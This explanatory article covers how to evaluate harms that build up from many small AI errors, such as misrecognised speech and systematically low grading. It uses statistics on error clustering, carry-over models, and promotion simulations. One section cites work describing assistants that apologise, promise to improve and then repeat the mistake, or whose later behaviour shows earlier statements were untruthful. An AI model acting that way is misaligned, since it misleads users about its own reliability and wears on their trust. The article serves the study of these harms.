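# Evaluating harms that build up from many small AI errors

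## Cumulative harm and how AI errors are usually scored

Cumulative harm is damage to a person from many errors that would each be minor alone. It is hard to evaluate in AI systems because the usual tests score one reply or decision at a time, while people use the same assistant every day for years or have the same model judge their work repeatedly. Research on the problem comes from computer science and psychology, and it draws on some ideas from moral philosophy that are decades older than chatbots.

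Suppose, for illustration, that a person makes ten requests a day to a voice assistant, that it mishears one in ten, and that each mishearing takes ten seconds to correct. Over a year, the person loses about an hour to 365 mishearings, which few people would call an injury. But by then they may also have stopped using their own accent around the device, or stopped using the device at all. Surveys find both reactions. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented US dialects, of whom 82.8% said they repeat themselves when a system fails. In Atlanta, 58.1% said they change how they speak. Almost half of the whole group selected "stop using technology" as one of several coping strategies, but all of them had reported using voice technology regularly, so the figure can't mean that half had given it up for good.

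A *turn* is one message from a user and the system's reply. A *session* is one uninterrupted conversation or period of use. A *trajectory*, here the whole year, is the ordered series of the person's interactions with the system, including their timing and the changes in both the person and the system. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use the word in much the same sense in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They point out that a log of the conversations captures only part of the trajectory, because what happens next also depends on how the user interpreted a reply and on advice from elsewhere. *Exposure* is the number of interactions or decisions in which the person could have met an error, which is 3,650 in the example.

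Two kinds of error come up most often in this subject. *Misrecognition* means getting a person's words, name or identity wrong. *Undervaluing* means rating their work, ability or needs lower than the facts warrant, as when a grading model marks one student's essays a point too low every time. People usually notice misrecognition at once, for example when a device plays the wrong song, but a student whose essays are undervalued may never find out. A survey of users could therefore pick up much of the misrecognition and miss almost all of the undervaluing.

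### The per-turn score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, list MMLU and GSM8K among the most widely adopted ones for language models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on several dozen subjects, GSM8K of arithmetic word problems at school level. The tester puts an item to the model, marks the answer 1 or 0, and starts afresh with the next item. With *n* items and scores s₁ to sₙ, the result is the plain average:

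score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Speech recognition has its own version, the word error rate. Evaluators count the words that the system substituted, dropped or inserted, and divide by the number of words the speaker said, so one mistake in twenty words gives 5%. Both are per-turn metrics in the sense that evaluators score single outputs and then average over all of them.

If the items are independent, their order doesn't matter, anyone can rerun the test, and the uncertainty in the average is easy to calculate. This design is well suited to deciding which of two models answers chemistry questions better. But because nothing that happens on item 17 can affect item 18, the test cannot detect *carry-over*, an effect of one interaction that lasts into later ones, in the person or in the system's memory. The items also aren't linked to particular users, so the average would be the same whether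 a thousand users shared the errors evenly or fifty users met nearly all of them.

Speech tests are a partial exception, because their recordings come from identifiable speakers and researchers can calculate an average for each group. Earlier studies that Liang and Wassink review did this and found that commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made more errors with African American speakers than with white speakers. Group averages are much more informative than one overall figure, but they are still averages over recordings, so they do not show whether a given speaker has the same trouble from one month to the next.

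Even within a single conversation, errors don't seem to be independent. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in chat models, mostly scores a model's opening reply. In a follow-up experiment, a language model played the user and continued the conversations for three more exchanges. A violation in the opening reply predicted further violations. This may simply be because some questions keep prompting the same fault, so the result doesn't prove that one error leads to another. Because the user was simulated, the experiment also doesn't show how real people fare. Still, someone who keeps talking after a bad first reply is more likely to get another violation than the benchmark's average suggests.

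Several recent papers argue that common tests of AI systems are poor at detecting harms that develop over time. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, says that benchmarks and one-shot preference tests are strong indicators of immediate quality but weak indicators of delayed consequences such as regret or gradual over-reliance. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) adds that single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harms differ in kind as well as in length, because the timescale affects what counts as a harm and whether the person can perceive it. It says existing safety frameworks mostly cover single-turn harms. These papers discuss what tests can detect but don't measure how much harm the tests have missed.

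### Interactions that "collectively harm the user"

Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) describe the missing category more precisely in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* Developers commonly judge a chat model by whether its replies are helpful, honest and harmless. Alberts et al. object that these criteria mostly concern the content of the replies, whereas whether a remark treats someone well depends on the situation and on the earlier interactions between the two parties.

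It therefore sorts harms by how they come about. Some interactions harm the user directly, for instance through slurs or through condescension that would look friendly in a transcript. Others cause harm through what the user does after receiving false information or being pressured emotionally. The rest "collectively harm the user". In these interactions, the system is subtly dismissive, tactless or controlling, and the damage to the user's wellbeing or self-image builds up over time, even if no single instance bothered them.

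The paper's main example is a system that repeats a mistake the user took care to correct. Other examples are a system that retains nothing from an earlier conversation the user considers significant, and one whose later behaviour shows that something it expressed earlier was not truthful. A grader that scores each turn separately struggles with this last case. If a system got a user's name wrong on Monday, apologised and promised to get it right next time, the apology would earn full marks. If it made the same mistake on Thursday and apologised again, that reply would also earn full marks, and only someone who read both days together would see the fault. Alberts and colleagues therefore propose that a system should apologise only if it actually learns from the mistake.

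Why should any of this count as harm, when it could be mere poor service? The paper's answer rests on respect, in the sense of treating people in a way that gives due weight to features everyone has as a person. It draws on Kant and later moral philosophy, on person-centred care in medicine, and on a psychological theory according to which people's motivation and wellbeing suffer when they lack a sense of autonomy, of competence and of connection to others. From these it derives duties of three kinds:

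- *Autonomy.* The system should not manipulate users, act on their behalf without permission, or treat them as a label by drawing conclusions from demographic facts.
- *Competence.* It should treat users as capable equals, without talking down to them, and should let them communicate in the dialect in which they feel most proficient.
- *Self-worth.* It should take what users tell it seriously, keep track of sensitive matters so as not to stumble into them again, and give everyone the same individual attention.

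The duty about dialect applies closely to the voice assistant. A person who has to put on a different accent has a complaint under this duty even if the device then carries out every request, but a measure of completed requests would not reveal the problem.

The framework is conceptual and includes no measurements. Its psychological evidence is largely about how people treat one another. Experiments have found that people apply social norms to computers too, but it isn't obvious that a smart speaker can damage someone's self-worth as a dismissive colleague can. The category also assumes some kind of relationship between user and system. A job applicant whom a screening model repeatedly marks down has no such relationship, so a different justification is needed for counting that kind of undervaluing as a harm.

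### Micro-inequities and accumulative harms

Part of that basis comes from the study of workplaces. In 1973 the economist Mary Rowe took a job at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that included finding out what held back under-represented groups there. Rowe found fewer large obstacles than expected, but many small ones. Rowe named these micro-inequities, a term that MIT's *Promoting Equity in Organizations* describes as an extension of Chester Pierce's 1970 work on racist microaggressions. Rowe (1990), in *Barriers to Equality*, defines them as "apparently small events which are often ephemeral and hard to prove", often unintentional and frequently unrecognised by the person responsible. The paper compares them to drops of water, which can be destructive when continuous even though a single drop has little effect. Micro-inequities do damage by excluding people and making them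 less confident and less productive.

The water comparison doesn't explain how the drops add up. In *The moral status of micro-inequities*, the philosopher Samantha Brennan sets out several possibilities that matter for measurement. One is that an act counts as wrong only once its badness reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 3, twenty acts at level 2 are each innocent but together make a serious wrong. Another is that each act is slightly wrong and the total is the sum. A third is that the total is worse than the sum of its parts. Brennan favours the threshold view but doubts that the dispute will be easy to settle, and she leaves the actual mechanism to workplace sociologists.

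If total harm were simply the sum of the harm from each error, an evaluator could multiply the average harm per interaction by the number of interactions, without knowing who was harmed. If errors cause harm only past a threshold, the evaluator needs to know how many each person encountered, because a hundred errors spread over a hundred people may harm nobody, while the same hundred could do real damage to one person. If errors do more harm in combination than they would separately, the evaluator also needs to know which ones occurred together.

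Brennan also cites a field study of coffee shops, which found that women waited on average 20 seconds longer than men for a comparable order. Brennan thinks that even years of this, taken alone, would be no big deal, but that it begins to matter when similar inequalities run through every other part of a person's life. The same may well hold for the hour lost to the voice assistant. A test of one product could correctly show that its burden is trivial, even though the person has the same trouble with their phone, their car and their bank's telephone line.

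Joel Feinberg's concept of accumulative harms, from legal philosophy, is similar. *Rights against Polluters* (Kernohan, 1995) defines an accumulative harm as one that the actions of many people bring about when no single person's action would be sufficient to cause it. Car exhaust is the standard case. The concept fits AI imperfectly, since Feinberg had many agents in mind and the voice assistant is one system acting many times. If anything, this makes responsibility easier to assign, because one company could fix its speech recogniser, while no driver can clean up a city's air alone. The combined harm from the bank, the car and the phone is much closer to the exhaust case, because several agents contribute to it.

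### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that an assistant harms people with a certain accent combines at least three claims: its errors recur, they affect the same people, and those people end up worse off. Each of these could be true while the next is false.

Researchers can show that errors recur just by watching a system in use for long enough. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Amazon smart speakers in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks. A purpose-built recorder with each speaker kept running for ten seconds after every exchange to capture the person's reaction. The speakers frequently misinterpreted what people wanted, and attempts to correct them often led to further errors because the corrections didn't address the original misunderstanding. This is good evidence that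 errors recurred in those homes, but the study can't show that older people experience more errors than younger people, because it included no younger households for comparison.

Showing that errors fall on the same people requires a record that links each error to a person. The record also has to cover enough time to distinguish someone the system persistently fails from someone who happened to get several errors in one week.

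Whether people are worse off is the hardest of the three to establish, and counting errors can even give the wrong answer. A participant in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) had trouble with an assistant that cut off dictated text messages. The failures eventually stopped because the participant had come to "barely use it" for texting, but an error log would show this as an improvement. Another participant said they "don't sweat it too much" when the assistant fails, so failures alone don't show that people are worse off.

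Not every change in a user is a harm. Li and colleagues note that advice is often meant to change what people believe or do, and that a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. They ask evaluators to name an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to use of the system, allowing for the possibility that a person's isolation led them to use the assistant. Feinberg offers a way to choose the outcome. He says that harm to a person, in the usual legal sense, requires that someone has invaded one of their interests. A person who speaks more slowly to a kitchen speaker may have had no important interest invaded. A more serious interest is at stake for the respondent who told Liang and Wassink, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

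The results of an audit also depend on when users are questioned. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) describes a user who at first likes getting food recommendations that match their culture but finds them reductive after learning to recognise stereotyping. Auditors who questioned this user in the first month and the twelfth would report different results, even though the recommendations hadn't changed. Effects also vary in how long they last. In the survey by Chandra and colleagues, people who had had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot reported effects lasting a few days in 34.1% of cases, a few weeks in 27.6% and up to a year or more in 7.6%. The researchers recruited only people with such an experience, so these figures don't measure how common the experiences are, but a study that followed its users for a single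 week would have missed much of what they described.

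## What an average error rate leaves out

Suppose that a system gets each interaction wrong with probability p. It then gets one interaction right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a user meets at least one error is whatever remains:

P(at least one error in n interactions) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system errs with probability p on each interaction, the expected number of errors over n interactions is np. At a 1% error rate, 200 interactions bring two errors on average and an 87% chance of at least one. Most people who use such a system ten times a day will encounter an error within three weeks.

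In *FLAME*, Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) describe a filter that keeps a medical chat system off banned topics. The filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages. Over a chat of five messages, the formula gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm, or 9.5% if the filter checks the user's messages as well as the replies. The researchers argue that errors should be measured per session, because a user who has met one false alarm considers the whole conversation spoiled.

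In live use, though, the number of chat sessions with a reported false alarm was only about 1.8 times what the per-message rate implied, well short of five or ten times. *FLAME* attributes this to real conversations being mostly about safe topics, which gave the filter fewer chances to go wrong than in testing. The ratio could also be low because users may not report every false alarm, or because false alarms may cluster in the same conversations. The ratio alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

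Bunching matters because the formula for the chance of at least one error holds only if errors are independent, meaning that an error in one interaction makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. When errors bunch, more people get none and the rest get several each. The expected count, np, is the same however the errors are arranged.

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024), a language model questions another model over several rounds and gives feedback on its answers. If the interviewer's mistakes had been independent, the share of interviews with correct feedback throughout would have dropped by about 9% by the second round and 18% by the third. The actual drops were 1.6% and 4%, because the mistakes tended to occur in the same interviews.

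### Two worlds with the same score

Errors that cluster on the same person can continue for years, which makes them more serious than errors that cluster within one conversation. Suppose 1,000 users each have 200 interactions with a system whose average error rate is 1%, for a total of 200,000 interactions and about 2,000 errors. In world A, every user faces the same 1% rate. In world B, 100 users face a 10% rate and the other 900 see no errors. A per-turn metric gives 1% in both worlds.

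Users in world A average two errors each. In world B, 100 users average 20 each and the rest have none. An evaluator who counted only how many people had met at least one error would prefer world B, where 100 people have, to world A, where about 866 have. The ranking reverses if the evaluator counts people who have met ten or more. In world A there is only about a 4% chance that any of the 1,000 users has met that many, while in world B nearly all of the 100 have.

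The variance of the error counts captures the difference. Let σ² be the variance of the error rates that different users face, and suppose that errors are independent once a user's own rate is fixed. Part of the variation in counts is luck, since a user with rate pᵢ gets a count with variance npᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The rest is inequality, because the users' expected counts npᵢ themselves differ, with variance n²σ². Averaging the luck over all users and adding the inequality gives

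variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ = σ² / [p(1 − p)]

Here ρ is the *within-person correlation*, the degree to which errors cluster on the same people. It is 0 if everyone faces the same error rate, and 1 if the system always fails some people and never fails the rest. In world B, σ² is 0.0009 and p(1 − p) is 0.0099, so ρ is about 0.09. Because ρ is multiplied by n − 1, even a correlation this small raises the standard deviation of the error count (the square root of the variance) from about 1.4 in world A to 6.1 in world B.

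The gap grows the longer people use the system. After ten interactions each, the standard deviations are 0.31 and 0.42, and a modest study could easily miss the difference. After 3,650 interactions, a year's use at ten a day, they are 6 and 110. With one interaction per person, the term in square brackets equals 1 whatever ρ is, so the two worlds are statistically identical. A benchmark that takes one item from each person therefore can't detect clustering, however many items it contains.

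World B also shows how easily clustering could be mistaken for contagion, in which one error causes the next. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' real questions, reports an "error propagation rate", the probability that a wrong reply is followed by another wrong reply. In world B that rate would be 10%, ten times the overall error rate, even though no error causes another. Contagion does happen, as it did when older adults recorded by Mahmood and colleagues tried to correct their smart speakers, but a log of right and wrong replies would not have been enough to tell it apart from clustering.

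### Clustering in real systems

Survey statisticians call the term in square brackets the design effect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies it to models that label texts when each person has written several of them. In Anglin's simulations, the model's accuracy varies from person to person, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points. This gives a ρ of about 0.1, which Anglin treats as moderate and which is close to the value in world B. Anglin assumed this variation rather than measuring it in a real system.

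Anglin aims to get the margin of error right. World B has a design effect of 19, so its 200,000 interactions estimate the average error rate no more precisely than about 10,500 independent ones would. For this purpose, analysts correct for ρ and then ignore it. Anyone studying cumulative harm would want ρ itself reported, and evaluators who calculate a design effect already have the data to report it.

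*Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) tested a speech recogniser called CrisperWhisper on about five minutes of speech from each of 13 people. The average word error rate was 9.88%, but few speakers were close to that. Nine had rates between 6% and 8.5%, two were above 14%, and one was at 32.39%. The recogniser made 399 errors on that person's speech, compared with 34 for the best-recognised speaker.

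Lipreading systems, which transcribe speech from video of the mouth, show a similar skew. In *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026), the mean character error rate over 106 speakers was 14.65%, but the median was 7.3%, and individual rates ranged from 1.0% to 52.2%. The speakers ranked in almost the same order of difficulty for two of the study's models (a rank correlation of 0.989), and nine of the ten hardest speakers for one model were among the ten hardest for the other.

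If commercial products behave in the same way, someone whom one product misrecognises can't expect switching to another to help much, and their phone, car and bank are all likely to misrecognise them. But the two lipreading models came from the same project, so they had more in common than rival products would. The worst-recognised speakers were mostly professionals, and part of their disadvantage came from what they had recorded rather than from their faces and voices. Spontaneous speech alone added 12.7 points to the error rate.

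ρ is generally hard to estimate because people use a system for different things, and someone who brings harder tasks will see more errors even if the system treats everyone alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a similar problem with models that judge the same answer many times. When the analysis pooled correct and incorrect answers, two models' repeated judgments appeared far more correlated than those of the other models. The difference vanished once the analysis separated correct answers from incorrect ones. An evaluator of a voice assistant would likewise need to compare people making similar requests before concluding that the assistant makes more errors with certain voices.

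Chance alone can also make some users look persistently prone to errors. Even in world A, about one user in 1,000 will meet eight or more errors, at least four times the average. Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, but also that badly designed subgroup analysis finds subgroups that aren't real. One way to check is to split each person's record into an earlier and a later half. The user in world A with the most errors in the earlier half will probably be back near the average in the later half, while the hundred users in world B will meet as many errors as before. Audits of decision systems use a related measure, the systemic failure ratio, which compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance.

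### How damage grows with the number of errors

To estimate harm from the number of errors, we need a rule for how much damage a given number of errors does. Which of the two worlds is worse depends on that rule. The table applies four rules to the same 1,000 users. Its units are arbitrary, so figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| How damage grows | Total in world A | Total in world B |
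|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the count (1 unit per error) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Only at a threshold (1 unit for each user who reaches ten errors) | under 1 | about 100 |
| People get used to errors (each does half the damage of the one before) | about 1,270 | about 200 |
| With the square of the count | about 6,000 | about 41,800 |

Brennan favours the threshold rule for micro-inequities, and it makes world B incomparably worse. The squared rule represents errors that do more harm together than they would separately. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) includes a squared term in the cost of relying on an AI provider, on the grounds that large errors are disproportionately expensive where lawsuits or safety incidents are possible. That term squares the size of errors rather than their number, but the arithmetic is the same. When damage grows more than proportionally, the spread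 of errors matters as well as their average.

If people get used to errors, total damage is six times as high in world A as in world B, because most of world B's errors affect people who are already used to them. But each of the hundred in world B suffers about two units of damage, while users in world A average 1.27, so someone who cares about the worst-off person would still prefer world A.

Experiments have given different answers about which rule is right. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that the damage was close to proportional to the number of errors. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to produce a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on further tasks, each of which paid $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The average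 bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Every two extra errors lowered the average bid by two or three cents, with no sign of a threshold or of levelling off. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

But a lower bid isn't an injury. People who have watched a tool fail half the time ought to pay less for it. If anything, these participants reacted too mildly, since the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50% while their bids fell by about a fifth. (The comparison is rough, because they had to write the prompts for the later tasks themselves.)

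Trust has followed a different pattern in studies of robots. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot arm that froze, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, and later failures had no significant effect on it. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), trust in a robot that helps people bathe dipped when the robot began to make mistakes, then returned almost to its starting level although the mistakes continued. The study couldn't establish why, but suggested that people may have seen the errors as minor.

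Both results look like habituation, but they measure what people thought of a robot, and the puzzle sessions lasted only about half an hour. A person who no longer minds being misheard still spends ten seconds on each correction, so annoyance could follow the third row of the table while lost time follows the first.

People can also become more sensitive to errors as they repeat. An earlier experiment by Nesset and colleagues, reviewed by Tabatabaei and colleagues, found that a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure. The same may happen with the assistant that apologises on Monday and gets the same name wrong on Thursday. Its second mistake may do more damage than the first because of the apology in between, and a rule based only on the number of errors would miss this.

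The nearest evidence on harms that build up over years comes from how people treat each other. *Discrimination and Health* reports results from a large German panel surveyed in 2024. Among people who never experienced discrimination in everyday life, 30.1% rated their general health as fair to very poor, compared with 34.6% of those who experienced it rarely or sometimes and 46.8% of those who experienced it often or very often. The second increase is much larger than the first, as it would be if harm grew faster than the number of incidents. For mental health, the two increases were nearly equal. However, "sometimes" and "often" aren't counts, so the true relationship could have a different shape, and people in poor health may experience or notice more discrimination. The survey also didn't cover machines.

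Counting errors works better for misrecognition, such as a misheard request, than for undervaluing, such as a grade that is too low, because a count leaves out the size and direction of each error. Two grading models could each be wrong by exactly one point on every essay, so that their average error is the same size, but one errs up or down at random and the other always grades too low. After 200 essays, the random model's errors have mostly cancelled, and a student's total is typically within about 14 points of the truth (the square root of 200). The biased model's total is 200 points too low. Over n results, the total random error grows with the square root of n, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to n, or faster if each result determines who gets the next opportunity, as in models of promotion.

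### Carry-over and recovery

A total also ignores timing. Twenty errors in one afternoon are a different experience from twenty spread over a year, because people recover in between. A simple way to represent recovery is to let part of yesterday's damage fade before adding today's:

H(t) = λH(t − 1) + s·e(t)

H(t) is the damage a person carries at the end of day t, e(t) is the number of errors that day, and s is the damage each error does. The carry-over factor λ is the fraction of damage that remains from one day to the next, ranging from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

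Suppose a person takes one unit of damage every day. If λ is 0.9, the damage climbs for a few weeks and then levels off at 10, where the tenth that fades each day equals the one unit that arrives. When λ is below 1, the ceiling is 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 1, there is no ceiling, and the damage reaches 365 after a year. The error rate is the same in both cases, so measuring errors better would not show evaluators which case applies to a person.

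Short studies also have trouble distinguishing damage that heals slowly from damage that never heals. Suppose one error a day adds one unit of damage, and λ is the share of damage that remains from one day to the next. With λ at 0.99, the damage after four weeks is 24.5 units, compared with 28 if nothing heals, and ordinary noise could hide that difference. After a year, the figures are 97 and 365. When λ is well below 1, the timing of errors also matters. With λ at 0.9, an error every ten days never pushes the damage much above 1.5 units, but twenty errors in one day push it to 20. If harm starts at, say, five units, only the twenty errors in one day would cause it.

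Researchers have estimated carry-over factors for mood. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, people chose between gambles and guaranteed rewards and repeatedly rated their happiness. On average, the influence of each outcome shrank to 0.67 of its previous size with every further trial. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* fitted a similar model and got 0.40. At those rates, between 1% and 14% of an outcome's influence is left five trials later. If irritation at a voice assistant faded that fast, it would hardly accumulate.

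That is a real argument against worrying about small errors, but it covers only passing mood in a laboratory game. The model in the latter study also explained only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Research on daily stress covers a longer timescale. *Daily Stress Processes as Potential Intervention Targets to Reduce Gender Differences* separates *reactivity*, the change in someone's mood on the day of a stressful event, from *residue*, the change still present the day after. Reactivity corresponds roughly to s in the equation and residue to λ. According to the paper, no earlier research had considered both together with how often stressful events occur, so the equation's inputs are poorly known even for ordinary human stress.

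Some damage may fade and some may not. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, models this with a trace of harm that decays and a lasting "scar" that grows whenever the trace exceeds a threshold. The paper attaches these quantities to parts of an agent's environment, but they also fit a person quite well. For example, someone's annoyance at failed dictation might wear off between failures until one bad week makes them give up dictating for good.

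A single number H is a simplification. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) replaces it with a list of things a person carries into the next interaction, including competence, reliance on the system, acquired biases and sense of control. These can change in opposite directions. In one experiment the paper discusses, medical students trained with an AI that was systematically wrong about one type of case. When they later worked without the AI, they repeated its mistake but did slightly better than the control group on cases where it had been right. Combining the two effects into one score would have hidden both.

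Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues define the lasting effect of a history of use as the difference between the state a person ends up in and the state they would have reached under some alternative history. The alternative could be life without AI or the same assistant with fewer errors. Because the effect is a difference, a smaller gap between two groups may mean that the harmed group recovered or that the comparison group got worse, and only separate measurements of each group can show which. The same two experiences may also leave a person in a different state depending on which came first, and a sum of errors can't represent that.

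### When the average is enough

An average error rate represents cumulative harm fairly well if damage is proportional to the number of errors, errors are spread evenly over users, and nothing carries over from one interaction to the next. Each person's expected harm is then the error rate multiplied by the number of interactions and the damage per error. A typing aid that delays every user by two seconds per error probably comes close to meeting these conditions.

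Which conditions matter depends on the purpose. A company estimating only the total hours its customers lose, for example, doesn't need an even spread, since proportional damage comes to 2,000 units in both worlds. With steady fading, the average still gives the total if λ is known, below 1 and the same for everyone, because each error then causes s/(1 − λ) units of damage over all the days it lasts. Using the average to work out who bears the harm does require an even spread, because no calculation from the overall average can recover the hundred people in world B.

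Li and colleagues go further and hold that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. Their examples include an answer that gains credibility through repetition, and personal details that a user shares for separate tasks but that reveal much more when combined. Neither has to involve an error, so the average error rate is the wrong starting point for harms of this kind, however errors are spread or carried over.

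### Why counts of events need a denominator

Many systems in everyday use have no error rate on record, only a pile of complaints or incident reports. Such a count is a product of several things:

reported events = exposure × errors per interaction × share of errors that someone reports

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes essentially the same point, that raw counts combine how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how readily people notice and report the harm. If complaints about an assistant double in a year, the assistant may have become worse, it may have twice as many users, or a newspaper may have told people where to complain.

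Driverless cars are the best-developed case. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that US crash reports for automated vehicles omit the distance driven, so an operator with more cars on the road will tend to have more reports however safe its cars are. The paper contrasts these reports with an analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, which compared their crashes per mile with benchmarks for human drivers. Even that comparison holds only for similar roads, places and driving conditions.

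Conversational AI has no standard measure of exposure comparable to miles driven for cars, so researchers look for substitutes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing incident counts by a proxy for exposure suited to each kind of system. Its model also corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from bursts of public attention. These corrections help only with events that somebody recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, acknowledges that slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce a single reportable event, and that its counts probably understate them.

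An error rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from the documentation of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses. The rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures, because a prompt could produce a bad response on some attempts and not on others. One of the four prompts did so in about half of its attempts.

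To measure cumulative harm, an evaluator has to divide each person's errors by that person's own interactions. Dividing all errors by all interactions gives 1% in both world A and world B. With separate counts for each user, the evaluator can estimate ρ, see who has crossed a threshold, and notice when someone stops using the system.

Giving up on a task that keeps failing lowers a person's error rate as well as their number of errors. One participant in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* called the assistant "a very good music player" but had grown wary of asking for musicians whose names it might not understand. Suppose such a person makes nine easy requests a day, which fail 5% of the time, and one difficult request, which fails 55% of the time. Their error rate is 10%. If they stop making the difficult request, the rate falls to 5%, although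 the assistant has not improved and they no longer hear the music they wanted.

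## Simulated workplaces with a small, repeated bias

A rating that is slightly too low does more damage when it also determines who gets the next opportunity, as ratings often do in a career. Careers last decades, and records of every rating and promotion over that time are hard to find, so some researchers have simulated whole companies, added a small bias against women, and counted how many men and women reach the top. In these models, the biased decisions are made by human managers.

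### The 1996 promotion simulation

Most of this work builds on a model that Martell, Lane and Emrich published in 1996. Their company has 1,425 positions on eight levels: 500 at the bottom, then 350, 200, 150, 100, 75 and 40, and 10 at the top. Every level starts with as many women as men. The simulation then goes through these steps:

1. Each employee gets a performance score from a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Men get a small bonus.
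2. A random 15% of the people at each level leave.
3. The company fills the vacancies from the top down, always promoting the highest scorers from the level below.
4. New employees, who are as likely to be women as men, fill the vacancies at the bottom.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until none of the original employees remain.

The bonus was so small that gender explained only 1% of the variance in scores. A share of variance r² corresponds to a gap between two equally large groups of

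d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

where d is Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. For r² = 0.01, d is 0.2, which is conventionally called small, and the men's bonus comes to about 2 points. Even so, men ended up with 65% of the positions at the top level, as Valian reports in *The Advancement of Women in Science and Engineering*. Valian draws the lesson that "piled one on top of the other, molehills are mountains."

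In the simplest version of the design, employees keep the score they arrived with, so the bias affects each person's score only once and only the selection repeats. A 2-point bonus makes little difference in the middle of the bell curve, where most people are, but a big difference at the far end, where scores thin out quickly. If a company with no career ladder picked the ten highest scorers out of 1,425 people in one round, about 64% of them would be men, which is nearly the simulation's result.

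Men's share grows faster if managers judge people afresh in each round. Suppose a company promotes the top tenth of the remaining candidates in each of three rounds. If everyone keeps one score, the top thousandth get through all three rounds, and 66% of them are men. If each round uses a new score with the same gap of 0.2 standard deviations, men's share reaches about 74%, because women face the disadvantage three times. Both versions could be called "accumulation", but the same person suffers a small error repeatedly only in the second.

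### The conditions behind the result

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, reran the 1996 simulation and found that its result depends on fairly specific conditions. Men's advantage takes decades of typical promotion cycles to develop. The gap between the average ratings of men and women has to stay constant, and the ratings of both groups have to vary equally widely. People also have to leave at random, at a low and constant rate.

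If 15% of employees leave each round, it takes about 45 rounds for the expected number remaining from the original 1,425 to fall below one. If the company promotes people once a year, that is about 45 years, which is longer than most careers. Few real companies keep the same structure and bias for that long.

In their extended simulations, Meldgin and colleagues found that bias had larger cumulative effects when fewer people left, probably because low turnover creates few vacancies and only the highest-rated people move up. The effects were smaller when leaving depended more strongly on good or poor performance. This makes sense, at least for poor performance. If the company loses its lowest-rated people first, the women who remain have had to perform slightly better than the men to stay, so the two groups' ratings end up closer together.

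The most surprising finding, reported by Meldgin and colleagues, is that a difference in how widely men's and women's ratings vary can often have a larger cumulative effect than a difference in their averages. The table shows why, using equal numbers of men and women with bell-shaped scores. In the middle column, men's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. In the right-hand column, the averages are equal but men's standard deviation is 10% larger.

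| Who gets selected | Share of men, higher average | Share of men, wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Top tenth | 58.7% | 55.4% |
| Top hundredth | 63.1% | 64.5% |
| Top thousandth | 66.3% | 73.3% |

A wider spread gives men more very high scores and more very low ones. These cancel out when the company selects half its people, but only the very high scores count when it selects one in a thousand. Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007), in *Simulating Gender Stratification*, had already tested a similar change by raising men's standard deviation by 20%. Women became scarcer at the top by about as much as when men got a bonus.

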